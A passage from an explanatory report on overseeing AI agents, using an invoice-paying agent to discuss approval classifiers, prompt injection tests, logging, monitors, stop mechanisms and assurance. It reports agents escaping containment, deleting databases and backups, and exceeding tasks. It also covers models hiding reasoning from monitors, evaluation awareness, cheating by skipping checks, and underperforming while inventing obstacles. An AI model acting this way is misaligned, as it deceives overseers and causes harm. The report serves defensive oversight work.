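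These results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's 89%, because the two tests measured different things. Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands. In Yang and colleagues' test, 132 of the 143 excessive actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up, so the checks had no access to it. Switching to stronger models didn't reliably help.

Adding one sentence to the request that stated the missing rule helped far more than using a stronger checker. In a repeat of the original test, the checks approved 67% to 92% of the 132 excessive actions. With the rule stated, they approved 8% to 26%, and they also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents redid the deletion and other maintenance tasks from the start with the rules stated, none proposed an excessive action in 384 runs. However, the researchers took the rules from the benchmark's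 own answers, and a real user may not think of every rule that matters.

Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved because only they know what they want, and their instructions always leave something out. They supported this partly by saying that no product relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent, but Claude Code now does this by default. The point about missing information still holds, and Yang and colleagues' results show how much it can matter. But a person can supply that information before the work begins instead of through dozens of prompts.

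In March, the programmer Simon Willison objected to relying on a classifier at all. He wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) that he was unconvinced by AI-based protection against prompt injection because it may not give the same answer every time. He preferred a sandbox that always enforces the same limits on files and network connections. In August he accepted that automated approval is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands had got past it. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, including a test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded.

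His objection matters most when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 69% of the time. Returning the decision to a person after three blocks in a row lowers this to about 30% for one session, but an attacker may be able to start another. Repeated attempts don't help against a rule that blocks every payment to an unknown account. This is a good reason to put fixed limits underneath automated approval, but not to go back to approval prompts, because people are even less consistent than classifiers.

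Neither company presents its system as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands. Anthropic calls automated approval "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure and advises checking changes there by hand. That advice is hard to reconcile with the finding that testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. It makes more sense for an engineer who knows that the next command affects a live database and has only a few decisions to make, but none of these experiments tested people in that position.

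### What a person should still decide

Reviewing an agent's plan is a good use of a person's attention. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, and developers seem to be more alert to an agent's general direction than to individual commands. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupted a working agent, the most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

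Reviewing a plan before the agent acts can also save work. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred checks at selected points during a task to a single check at the end. These checks saved the most time when the agent had made a mistake early.

Irreversible steps are worth a person's time because mistakes there do the most harm and the steps are rare. They made up only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's February data, so asking about each would cause few interruptions. A rule that picks out irreversible actions is also easier to write than one that picks out unsafe actions. There is no proof that people judge these steps well, but with so few to review, each can come with the fuller information that helped Hossain and colleagues' volunteers.

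Some choices depend on what the user values, so there is no correct answer for a classifier to find. In Yan's first group, 12 of 34 people let the agent add $12 of travel insurance and 22 refused, and neither choice was a mistake. A model might predict what a user would choose, but the user should still decide because it is their money. Messages to other people are similar. Vorwerck describes an engineering manager at Garner Health who uses automated approval in every session but has set it never to approve e-mails or chat messages, because he doesn't want the agent to act for him in dealings with other people.

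### Approval for the invoice agent

The company receives 20,000 invoices a year, or about 80 each working day. If the ones the agent pays average $100, it can pay 50 of the 80 on its own within its $5,000 daily limit. The other 30 go to the clerk.

The clerk's first decision should be about the plan. Before paying anything, the agent lists the day's invoices and asks whether the company is disputing any of them. The clerk might answer, "Hold everything from the roofing firm until the leak is fixed." An automated check can then compare each payment with that instruction.

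The fixed rules in the sample policy then handle the 50 small payments without prompting anyone. A classifier can cover cases the rules can't express, for example by recognising that an invoice for "gutter repairs" comes from the roofing firm under its other trading name. If the classifier blocks three payments in a row, the run stops and someone finds out why.

The clerk releases the other 30 payments one at a time, because a bank transfer is hard to reverse. A bare prompt such as "Pay $4,180 to the paper supplier?" gives the clerk very little information. A better prompt would show the order, the delivery record, the clerk's instructions from that morning and the date the supplier's account number last changed. At the speeds Hossain and colleagues measured, 30 decisions would take about 17 minutes a day with the fuller prompt and eight with the bare one. The extra nine minutes a day would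 be worthwhile if they prevented even one wrong payment of that size a year.

Some decisions require a check that a better display can't replace. If the supplier's account number changed last week, the clerk can't tell from the screen whether the change was genuine. Someone has to phone the supplier, using a number the company had before the change.

The agent should refer conflicts of value to whoever has the authority to settle them, and that may not be the clerk. If the company is short of cash, it may have to choose between paying a large supplier that offers a discount for early payment and a small one that might not survive a late payment. The agent can work out what each option would cost, but the finance director should decide.

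The company can also use Anthropic's method to test whether the clerk still catches bad payments. It could occasionally add a false payment to the queue, with an amount or an account that doesn't match the records, and have the payment software discard it if the clerk releases it. If the clerk releases most of these, the company should assume that nobody is checking the large payments, and fix that before a real payment goes wrong.

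## Monitoring: watching, stopping and undoing

Nobody looks at the invoice agent's 50 small daily payments before they go out. If one is wrong, the company has to find out afterwards and limit the damage. That takes logging to record what the agent did, monitoring to detect when something is wrong, intervention to stop the agent, and recovery to undo as much as possible.

Suppose a fraudster persuades an employee to change a courier firm's account number in the supplier file. On Friday afternoon the agent pays eight of the firm's invoices, each for $400. Every payment passes the sample policy because the account matches the file, and the fraudster receives $3,200.

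If the company only keeps a log, it has an accurate record of all eight payments, but nobody reads it until the courier asks a month later where its money is. A monitor might raise an alarm after the third payment, but if nobody on duty can stop the agent, the other five still go out. Summer Yue, for example, knew her agent was deleting e-mails but couldn't stop it from her phone. Stopping the company's agent after the third payment saves $2,000, but the first $1,200 is lost unless the bank can return it. Without a log, the company won't know which payments to reverse.

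In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that after this incident it paused its riskiest tests, then introduced real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

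### What to record

A bank's log shows that a payment happened but not why the agent made it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, its tool calls, their outcomes and its reasoning, including any plans it rejected. For one of the courier payments, a usable record might look like this:

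| Field | Entry | What the finance director can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The clerk, 1:30 p.m.: "Pay the supplier invoices that came in this week." | Whether anyone asked for this work |
| Plan | Match each invoice to an order, check the delivery, pay those that match. | Whether the agent understood the job |
| Tool call | Submit payment for order 7731, $400, at 2:14:07 p.m. | What the agent did, and when |
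| Authority | This copy's token, acting for the clerk, and the rule that allows up to $500 to the account on file | Which permission let the payment through |
| Result | The bank sent $400 to the account ending 0926. | Where the money went |
| Model version | The versions of the model, the agent's instructions and the payment tool | Whether the trouble began with an update |

In this case, the record shows that the agent was not at fault. The account ending 0926 matches the supplier file, so the director should find out who changed the file. Without the authority and result fields, it could look as if a hidden instruction had caused the payment.

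The result should come from the bank's reply, because the agent's summary can be false. The plan is also weaker evidence than the tool call, since a model can write one plan and act on another.

The company may not be able to log the model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares what AI providers disclose, found in May 2026 that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning but not the original text. Some of Anthropic's models omitted the reasoning by default. The company can partly make up for this by having the agent write its plan as an ordinary document before it pays anyone.

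The log also needs protection from the agent, which could overwrite it by mistake or on an attacker's instructions. The company can keep the log on a separate system where the agent can add entries but not change them. Each entry can include a code computed from the entry before it, so altering one entry breaks the codes that follow. Bengio and colleagues describe an IBM framework, AGENTSAFE, that ties every action to a cryptographic chain of evidence. Such a chain makes later tampering visible, but it can't show that an entry was true when it was written.

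Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. An agent that decides who gets a loan would be high-risk, but one that only pays suppliers probably would not.

### Following a job across several agents

A single job may involve several agents, each with its own log. A trace links their entries. The software gives the whole job one number and each step its own, and each entry includes the number of the step that started it. Engineers already use traces to follow a request through several ordinary programs. For one courier invoice, the trace might contain these steps:

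| Step | Started by | Agent | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clerk | Invoice agent | Began the payment run |
| 2 | Step 1 | Sub-agent | Read the invoice and returned "order 7731, $400" |
| 3 | Step 1 | Invoice agent | Asked the courier's agent for proof of delivery |
| 4 | Step 3 | Courier's agent | Returned a delivery note |
| 5 | Step 1 | Invoice agent | Submitted the payment |

If the courier had billed $40 and the agent paid $400, the trace would show that the mistake came from the sub-agent in step 2, but only because the entry includes the value the sub-agent returned. The "started by" column alone would lead from the payment straight back to the start of the run, skipping the step that went wrong.

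Bengio and colleagues assign the job of keeping these records consistent to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. That works within one company, but in this example the courier holds the entry for step 4. The company can send its trace number with the request, but the courier has to store the number and agree to hand over its entries if something goes wrong. The two firms would do best to settle this in their contract, before there is a dispute.

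### Rules, statistics and models

A rule-based monitor raises an alarm when a fixed condition holds, such as a payment to an account that changed in the past 30 days. This rule would have flagged the first courier payment. Rules take little compute and are predictable, but they miss anything their writers didn't think of.

A statistical monitor compares each action with what is normal. If a courier usually sends two invoices a month, three payments to it in one afternoon are unusual, even if nobody has written a rule about couriers. But the monitor needs a history, and a new supplier has none. It can also miss slow changes. A supplier that raises its prices by 2% a month charges 27% more after a year without a sudden jump.

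A model-based monitor is a second language model that reads the record and judges whether something is wrong. It might flag the e-mail requesting the new account number as out of character for the courier. It can handle situations that no rule covers, but it costs more to run and may judge the same record differently on another day. An attacker's text can also mislead it. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), having one leading model review another's actions and written reasoning is now typical.

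A model-based monitor can also review a whole job, while many safety controls check one action at a time. OpenAI found that checking individual actions is no longer enough for agents that run for days or weeks, because it doesn't show what the actions are leading to together. For instance, a monitor that reviews a month of payments could detect that a manager split one large purchase into twelve small orders.

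OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for the models its own staff use. The first is activation probes, which look for warning signs in the numbers a model computes internally. The next layers are a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. A company that rents a model over the internet can't use probes, because it has no access to the model's internal numbers. Monitoring at this depth is also expensive. OpenAI puts the compute cost at 20%, according to the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

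### Ten harmful actions in a million

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Imagine that agents take a million actions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- It catches 0.9 × 10 = 9 harmful actions.
- It wrongly flags 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 harmless actions.
- It therefore raises about 10,009 alarms, of which 9 are real, or about one in 1,100.

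At two minutes per alarm, a person would need about 334 hours, or 42 eight-hour days, to read them all. By then most of the harm would be done. The reviewer would also have to reject hundreds of false alarms in a row before reaching a real one, which can cause the same fatigue as approval prompts.

Catching more of the harmful actions barely raises the share of alarms that are real, because a monitor that caught all 10 would still raise about 10,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 111,000.

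The company can instead change which alarms a person reads. Suppose 0.8% of the actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's February data, and six of the 10 harmful actions are among them. The company could send a person only the alarms about irreversible actions. Or it could run every alarm through a second, slower check with the same accuracy as the first.

| What a person reads | Alarms | Harmful actions among them | Time at two minutes each |
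|---|---|---|---|
| Every alarm | About 10,009 | 9 | 334 hours |
| Alarms about irreversible actions | About 85 | About 5 | Under 3 hours |
| Alarms that pass the second check | About 108 | About 8 | Under 4 hours |

Reviewing alarms by severity means the work can be done in a morning, and it directs attention to the actions that do permanent harm. But nearly 10,000 alarms about reversible actions go unread, and about four of those are real. The company can accept this if it has another way to find and undo the actions behind those four, such as comparing its books with the bank's records every Friday.

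The table's figure for the second check is optimistic because it assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If one model flags a genuine payment, another often will too, so more false alarms would remain than the table shows. Both checks might also miss a harmful action that resembles routine work.

One company's invoice agent has a milder version of the problem. It handles 20,000 invoices a year with six tool calls each, so the same monitor would raise about 1,200 alarms from 120,000 calls, or five per working day. A reviewer could easily read five a day, but only about one alarm a year would be real, and the reviewer could miss it if they weren't paying attention that day. The company could test the reviewer by occasionally planting a false payment, as it does to test the clerk's approvals.

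### Written reasoning is getting harder to rely on

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Much of the evidence has come from the chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this text an opportunity for safety because a monitor can search it for an intent to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity might not last.

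The signs for monitoring were still fairly good in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning. In *Loss of Oversight*, published in May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

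AISI then tracked this in its pre-release tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

A monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. One test measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

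These tests measure what models can do, and the 40 minutes is an estimate of difficulty. A model that can do maths silently won't necessarily do its other work silently. AISI gave no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use, when nobody tells them to. It still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

An OpenAI study from November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), helps explain the trend. It used two abilities as stand-ins for monitorability. The first, solving problems without written reasoning, rose as models got better at predicting text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and also with some changes to a model's architecture. The second, controlling what the written reasoning contains, could increase with reinforcement learning,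 which rewards a model for good results, and with training on text that other models had generated.

Wang, Low and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The pretraining result is more worrying because pretraining aims to improve text prediction, so a developer could hardly avoid the effect without giving up some progress. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link and wants all the leading developers to publish their own figures.

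The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. This improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons. The training doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to satisfy one. It is not yet known whether the method would work on much more capable models.

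Outsiders could follow all this more easily if developers published regular measurements. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks the monitoring of written reasoning into a chain of five conditions and proposes an indicator for each. If several indicators worsen together, monitoring first failed at the earliest condition in the chain that no longer holds.

Monitoring of the invoice agent should therefore rely as little as possible on interpreting the model. A rule that compares the account number with recent changes to the supplier file works equally well whether or not the model writes down its reasoning. Rules like this are harder to write for agents that do open-ended work, such as research or programming, so deployers of those agents have more to lose if written reasoning becomes less useful. Those deployers should also retest any model-based monitor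 whenever the agent's model changes.

### Stopping within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages of a model's life. During research, OpenAI contains the model in sandboxes. When its own staff start using the model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. Once the public has access, OpenAI adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that the system automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

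OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system for stopping models' output. It connects every research job in which a model produces output, including agents in training and evaluation, and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to survive failures elsewhere in its infrastructure. If Control Room itself fails, the models' output stops too. This safeguard matters because stop mechanisms sometimes fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch didn't work when a research model escaped a restricted training environment at OpenAI in September 2026.

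The 35 seconds start at the decision to stop the agent, not at the harmful action. If a monitor needs two minutes to raise an alarm and a person needs five to decide, the agent can keep acting for over seven and a half minutes. An automatic stop removes the five-minute wait but will sometimes interrupt harmless work.

An agent can do a lot in 35 seconds. The Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's live database in nine. If the invoice agent makes a tool call every two seconds, it can finish nearly three more invoices in that time and spend up to $1,500 under the sample policy. A thousand agents working at the same pace would make 17,500 calls. Fast stopping is most useful against harm that builds up, such as a long series of wrong payments. To prevent a single destructive action, the company needs a permission that blocks it or a delay that gives someone time to cancel it.

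Control Room covers OpenAI's research, so a company with an invoice agent needs its own way to stop it. The company has to halt the model, cancel the agent's credentials, end any programs the agent started and clear the queue of payments. If it only halts the model, those programs may keep running, and the bank will still carry out any payment the agent has scheduled.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause new errors. Suppose someone halts the agent after the bank accepts a payment but before the agent marks the invoice as paid. On its next run, the agent finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. Payment software can prevent this by giving each invoice a unique reference and having the bank reject any payment whose reference it has already processed.

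The clerk should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. An unnecessary stop does very little harm, since 50 suppliers get their money a few hours late. For some agents, though, stopping is dangerous. One that controls the refrigeration in a food warehouse should hand over to an ordinary thermostat instead of switching off.

### What can be undone

Backups can undo an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't destroy them too. At PocketOS, an agent did destroy the backups. A company should store backups under credentials the agent never holds, and regularly practise restoring them.

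Restoring a backup also removes any good work done since. If the agent corrupts the supplier records at 3 p.m. and the last backup is from midnight, restoring it erases 15 hours of legitimate changes. A detailed log reduces the loss, because someone can repeat the good changes and leave out the bad ones.

With staged changes, the agent works on a copy, and the live system changes only after a test or a person has compared the copy with the original. Programmers already do this with code. The invoice agent could prepare its updates to the purchasing system the same way, so that discarding the copy would cancel them before they take effect. Staging helps less when other people are changing the live records at the same time, because the agent's copy soon goes out of date.

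Delaying payments gives the company time to stop them, and suppliers will rarely notice a few hours. If the payment software holds everything until 5 p.m., the clerk can cancel all eight courier payments after an alarm at any point in the afternoon and save the full $3,200. The company could hold payments to recently changed accounts for longer, until someone has phoned the supplier. Without a delay, an instant transfer can arrive within ten seconds, and recovery then depends on whether the money is still in the account and whether the banks cooperate.

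Some actions can't be undone. If an agent e-mails the company's supplier list to a stranger, the company can ask the stranger to delete it but can't make them forget what they read. Beyond that, it can only warn and compensate the people affected and correct any false statements. So before a company gives an agent a new tool, it's worth asking how someone would undo a mistake made with it. If they couldn't, the safeguards have to work before the action, through tighter permissions or a person's approval.

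### Are full records surveillance?

A complete record of what an agent does also records what its users do. The invoice agent's log shows when the clerk started work, what they typed and how quickly they released each payment. It also contains suppliers' e-mails, and perhaps a driver's apology for a delivery delayed by a hospital appointment. A personal agent's log could reveal its user's health, finances and friendships.

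The objection is practical as well as moral. A clerk who expects a manager to read every instruction may turn to a private chatbot that the company can't monitor. Logs are also a target, because a full record of a company's payments would help a fraudster. Bengio and colleagues note Google's warning that logs can contain sensitive inputs and so need their own protection.

But keeping no record would hurt the staff too, because if $3,200 disappears, the log may be the only proof that the clerk did nothing wrong. Bengio and colleagues also point to OpenAI's earlier proposal for an action ledger that lets users inspect what an agent has done on their behalf. A log is less like surveillance if the clerk can read it as well as the manager.

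Because most of the conflict is over what people write and most of the evidence about a payment is in what the agent did, the company can log every tool call in full but store only a reference number for each e-mail. The text stays in the mailbox under its usual access rules, and investigators can open a particular message when they have a reason to. The company can also ban using these logs to rate employees and require two people to approve any search by an employee's name.

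A company whose agent makes payments has to decide how long to keep the agent's records. If it deletes a clerk's instructions to the agent after 90 days, it may be unable to explain a fraud discovered in the sixth month. That risk probably justifies keeping payment records for years and the clerk's instructions through at least one annual audit. For a personal agent that reads someone's messages and books their holidays, the user should decide how long to keep the records and be able to delete them all.

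## Verification: what evidence supports relying on an agent

The company's log records what the invoice agent has already done, but the finance director also has to decide whether to rely on the agent next month. That decision requires verification, which means checking whether a stated property holds. The director can check the agent before it starts work, or check its finished work.

To verify an agent before use, a company tests it on sample jobs to predict how it will behave on real ones. It could run last quarter's invoices through the agent with payments switched off, or hide an instruction in one invoice to see whether the agent follows it. To verify finished work, someone checks a particular result, such as whether the bank sent a supplier the $4,180 due on its order. An agent that passes every test can still pay an invoice twice, and 14 correct payments don't show that it would ignore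 a fraudster.

Testing an agent beforehand and checking its results can partly substitute for each other. If a program compares each payment with the order before it is sent, the company needs less evidence that the agent's arithmetic is reliable. If checking a result takes as long as producing it, as it may with a long research report, the company has to rely more on earlier tests.

The companion report on agents in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, summarises Anthropic's advice to grade an agent's work with fixed rules where possible, a model where rules won't work, and a person where the result needs further confirmation. For the invoice agent, a rule can compare the payment with the order. A model can judge whether the agent's summary for the clerk leaves anything out, and a person can check a sample of the model's judgements.

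Assurance is the whole argument for relying on the agent for a stated use, so it differs from both kinds of checking. It can draw on tests, checks of finished work and facts about the surrounding systems. A test score provides no assurance until someone states what it is meant to justify.

### An assurance argument for the invoice agent

An assurance argument has a claim, reasons for believing it, evidence for each reason and conditions under which the evidence applies. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the written version a safety case. For the invoice agent, the claim might be that it can pay invoices of up to $500 without approval, and that the company should expect to lose less than $5,000 a year to wrong payments.

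| Reason | Evidence | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The agent seldom pays the wrong amount. | It paid 1,000 small invoices correctly with no help from the clerk. | The model, its instructions and the kinds of invoice stay the same. |
| Money can go only to accounts in the supplier file. | Testers submitted payments to 50 other accounts, and the payment software refused them all. | The agent has no other route to the bank. |
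| The account numbers in the supplier file are genuine. | Company rules tell staff to phone a supplier before changing its number. | Staff follow the rule, using a phone number the company already had. |
| No single day can go badly wrong. | The bank refuses payments above $500 and daily totals above $5,000. | Nobody raises the limits. |
| Someone soon notices a wrong payment. | An employee compares the payments with the company's records every Friday. | The records are correct. |

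After 1,000 correct payments, the company can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below about 0.3%. The agent makes 50 small payments a day, or about 12,500 a year, so the company should expect no more than about 38 wrong ones a year. If the wrong payments average $100 like the rest, they would cost at most $3,750 a year, which is within the claim.

The weakest premise is that the account numbers in the supplier file are genuine. The evidence for it is a rule, and nobody has checked whether staff follow it. The courier fraud in the previous section took $3,200 in one afternoon, nearly as much as the agent's own errors cost in a year, and every payment went to the account on file. One such fraud on top of those errors would push the total above the $5,000 in the claim. It would also get past the Friday check, because the employee would be comparing the payments with the same false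 account number.

The company could phone every supplier whose account number changed in the past year to confirm the change. If there were 60 of them, this would take an employee a day or two. The company could also send its own staff a fake request to change an account number and see whether anyone phones the supplier to check. Better tests of the agent, or tests of a newer model, wouldn't reduce the largest risk, because the agent did nothing wrong.

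*Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board on how financial firms should adopt AI, recommends something close to this argument for high-risk uses. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them. AIUC wants each firm to write an "assurance conclusion" for a specific deployment, covering the system and its approved limits, the tests, the remaining risks, who made the decision, and the changes that would require a new assessment.

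AIUC separates evidence that a safeguard exists from evidence that it works. Its example is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The settings that restrict the agent's payment tools show that the firm has installed a limit. To show that the limit holds, an independent tester has to try to make the agent exceed it. AIUC adds that the firm, not the tester, must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An assessment of the underlying model alone isn't enough for that decision, because the same model could run with a $500 limit at one company and no limit at another.

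### What no successes in 720 attacks can show

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing firm commissioned by Anthropic, ran one of the tests behind Anthropic's case for automated approval. The firm ran 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, 10 times each. Outside the test, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as by stealing data, committing fraud or phishing for passwords.

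| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with automated approval | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automated review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

Zero successes in 720 runs doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose every attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and that the runs are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no success in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

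(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

- If all 720 runs are independent, the bound is about 0.4%.
- If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the bound is about 4%.

The second figure matters because ten runs of one scenario repeat the same attack. If a model that resists an attack once will almost always resist it again, the other nine runs add very little evidence. The right bound is probably somewhere between the two, depending on how much a model's behaviour varies from run to run. For a company that receives 100 invoices a year with hidden instructions of this kind, the first bound would mean one successful attack every two and a half years, and the second would mean four a year.

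Neither bound applies to attacks unlike those in the test. The calculation treats the 72 scenarios as a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, but nobody could draw such a sample because criminals keep inventing new attacks. In August 2026, an attack from outside the set succeeded. The attacks in the test were also tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, while a real attacker could tune them against the model in use.

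The test is also weak evidence for automated approval itself. At the 0.09% success rate measured with no permission checks, an average of 0.65 out of 720 attacks would succeed, so a model without automated approval would have about an even chance of resisting them all. The models themselves account for most of the resistance to attack, and Anthropic says the results are best read as measuring the model rather than every safeguard a customer might have. The testers used their own browser connection, without the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI build into theirs. OpenAI had also updated its automated review by the time Anthropic published the results, so the Codex figures may be out of date.

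Apollo Research, a British AI safety start-up, tested the classifier behind automated approval with a different set of attacks. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier missed 12% of them. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the system it was protecting. Apollo tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, and the miss rate fell to 7%. Apollo's 7% is the classifier's failure rate, whereas Trajectory Labs' 0% is the whole agent's, so the two results don't conflict, but quoting only one would be misleading.

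Test results may also fail to predict how an agent behaves at work because the model recognises the test. Bengio and colleagues list this "evaluation awareness" among the tendencies that make AI systems harder to oversee. If an agent is more careful when an invoice looks artificial, it will do better on the test than at work. A company can reduce this problem by testing the agent on the company's own past invoices, which don't look artificial.

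A fixed list of attacks tests only for failures that someone thought to include. Anthropic's Petri, which Bengio and colleagues describe, searches more widely by having one agent build realistic situations for another and test its behaviour over many steps. Models then score the records and pass the most worrying cases to people. The UK AI Security Institute has used Petri in its own tests. This kind of search is good at finding new failures, but it doesn't measure how often an agent fails in ordinary work, because the searching agent deliberately looks for failures.

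### Finished work that only looks finished

Testing beforehand leaves much open, but judging an agent by its results can also mislead a company. A result can look right even though the agent skipped part of the work, and a failure can look unavoidable even though the agent could have succeeded.

An invoice agent could cheat by marking invoices as matched without looking up the orders. If 98% of the company's invoices are correct, 98% of the payments will be correct too, and someone who checks only the results will conclude that the agent is doing its job. Only the log of tool calls would show that the agent skipped the look-ups. AIUC therefore recommends monitoring the sequence of an agent's actions as well as its final output. It also recommends treating a model's own account of its reasoning as unverified.

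An agent might also do less than it could and not say so, for instance by dropping a working solution and reporting an obstacle that doesn't exist. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies adopting agents, lists deliberate underperformance in tests among the warning signs that call for immediate containment and investigation.

A person reading the finished work could easily miss that an agent had held back effort, because agents often fail at hard tasks and an invented obstacle looks much like a real one. Suppose an agent could complete 16% of a set of hard tasks but holds back without saying so and completes only 10%. A reviewer would need about 490 graded tasks at each level of effort to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, but most companies have only the one piece of work they asked for.

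The problem is smaller for routine invoices, because the company knows that nearly all of them should go through. It is greater in work where success is rare and nobody knows how much was possible. Suppose the agent also investigates disputed invoices and reports that it could resolve only two out of ten. The director can't tell from the report whether the other eight could have been resolved. The company could find out more by mixing in old disputes that an employee has already resolved. If the agent fails on those too, the director has reason to doubt its account of the rest.

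To catch cheating, the company has to examine how the agent reached a result that looks right, and to catch covert underperformance, it needs an independent estimate of how good the result could have been. Accepting work because it looks plausible skips both checks.

### What developers publish

A company that buys an agent will want to see the developer's evidence before running its own tests, but for most agents very little is public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It has 45 fields for each agent, from its price to how it can be stopped, or 1,350 fields in all.

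The index lists no public information for 227 of its fields, including 135 of the 240 on safety, evaluation and social impact. Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than of the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the index documents third-party testing for only three. Nine agents had published scores on capability tests, often without comparable information on safety.

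An invoice agent would belong to the worst-documented group, products for automating business work. These lacked 66% of the safety information, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat applications. Makers of business products tend to cite general security certificates instead. For example, HubSpot's Breeze agents had undergone penetration testing, in which a hired firm tries to break in, but HubSpot didn't publish the method or the results.

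A missing entry doesn't prove that a developer did no testing. Staufer and colleagues label such fields "none found" and use "none" only where they could confirm an absence. They relied on public documents, ran no tests themselves and may have missed material in languages other than English and Mandarin. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers provided substantive comments. Some developers may share test results privately with large customers, which would help those customers but not a small firm or an outsider who has to deal with the agent.

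Even good documentation about a model is not enough evidence for relying on an agent built on it. Almost all the agents in the index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which other software connects to tools, memory and a customer's data. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers who read only the model's documentation may get false assurance. The model's developer can't foresee every use, and the company using the agent can't see inside the model, so someone has to test the model and the connected software together.

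### Three schemes and what they can certify

Several organisations have tried to standardise the evidence. They differ in what they ask for and in whether anyone independent checks it.

The World Economic Forum's guide proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a document in which a company sets out what one agent may do in one workflow. The companion report by Bengio and colleagues organises current practice under ten principles. An agent should have only the access it needs, a traceable identity and records that investigators can check. Developers and deployers should test it before use, harden it against attack, examine how it behaves alongside other agents and monitor it while it runs. People should be able to stop it, understand its decisions and oversee the important ones. AIUC launched AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, in 2025.

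| Scheme | What it asks for | Who checks | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
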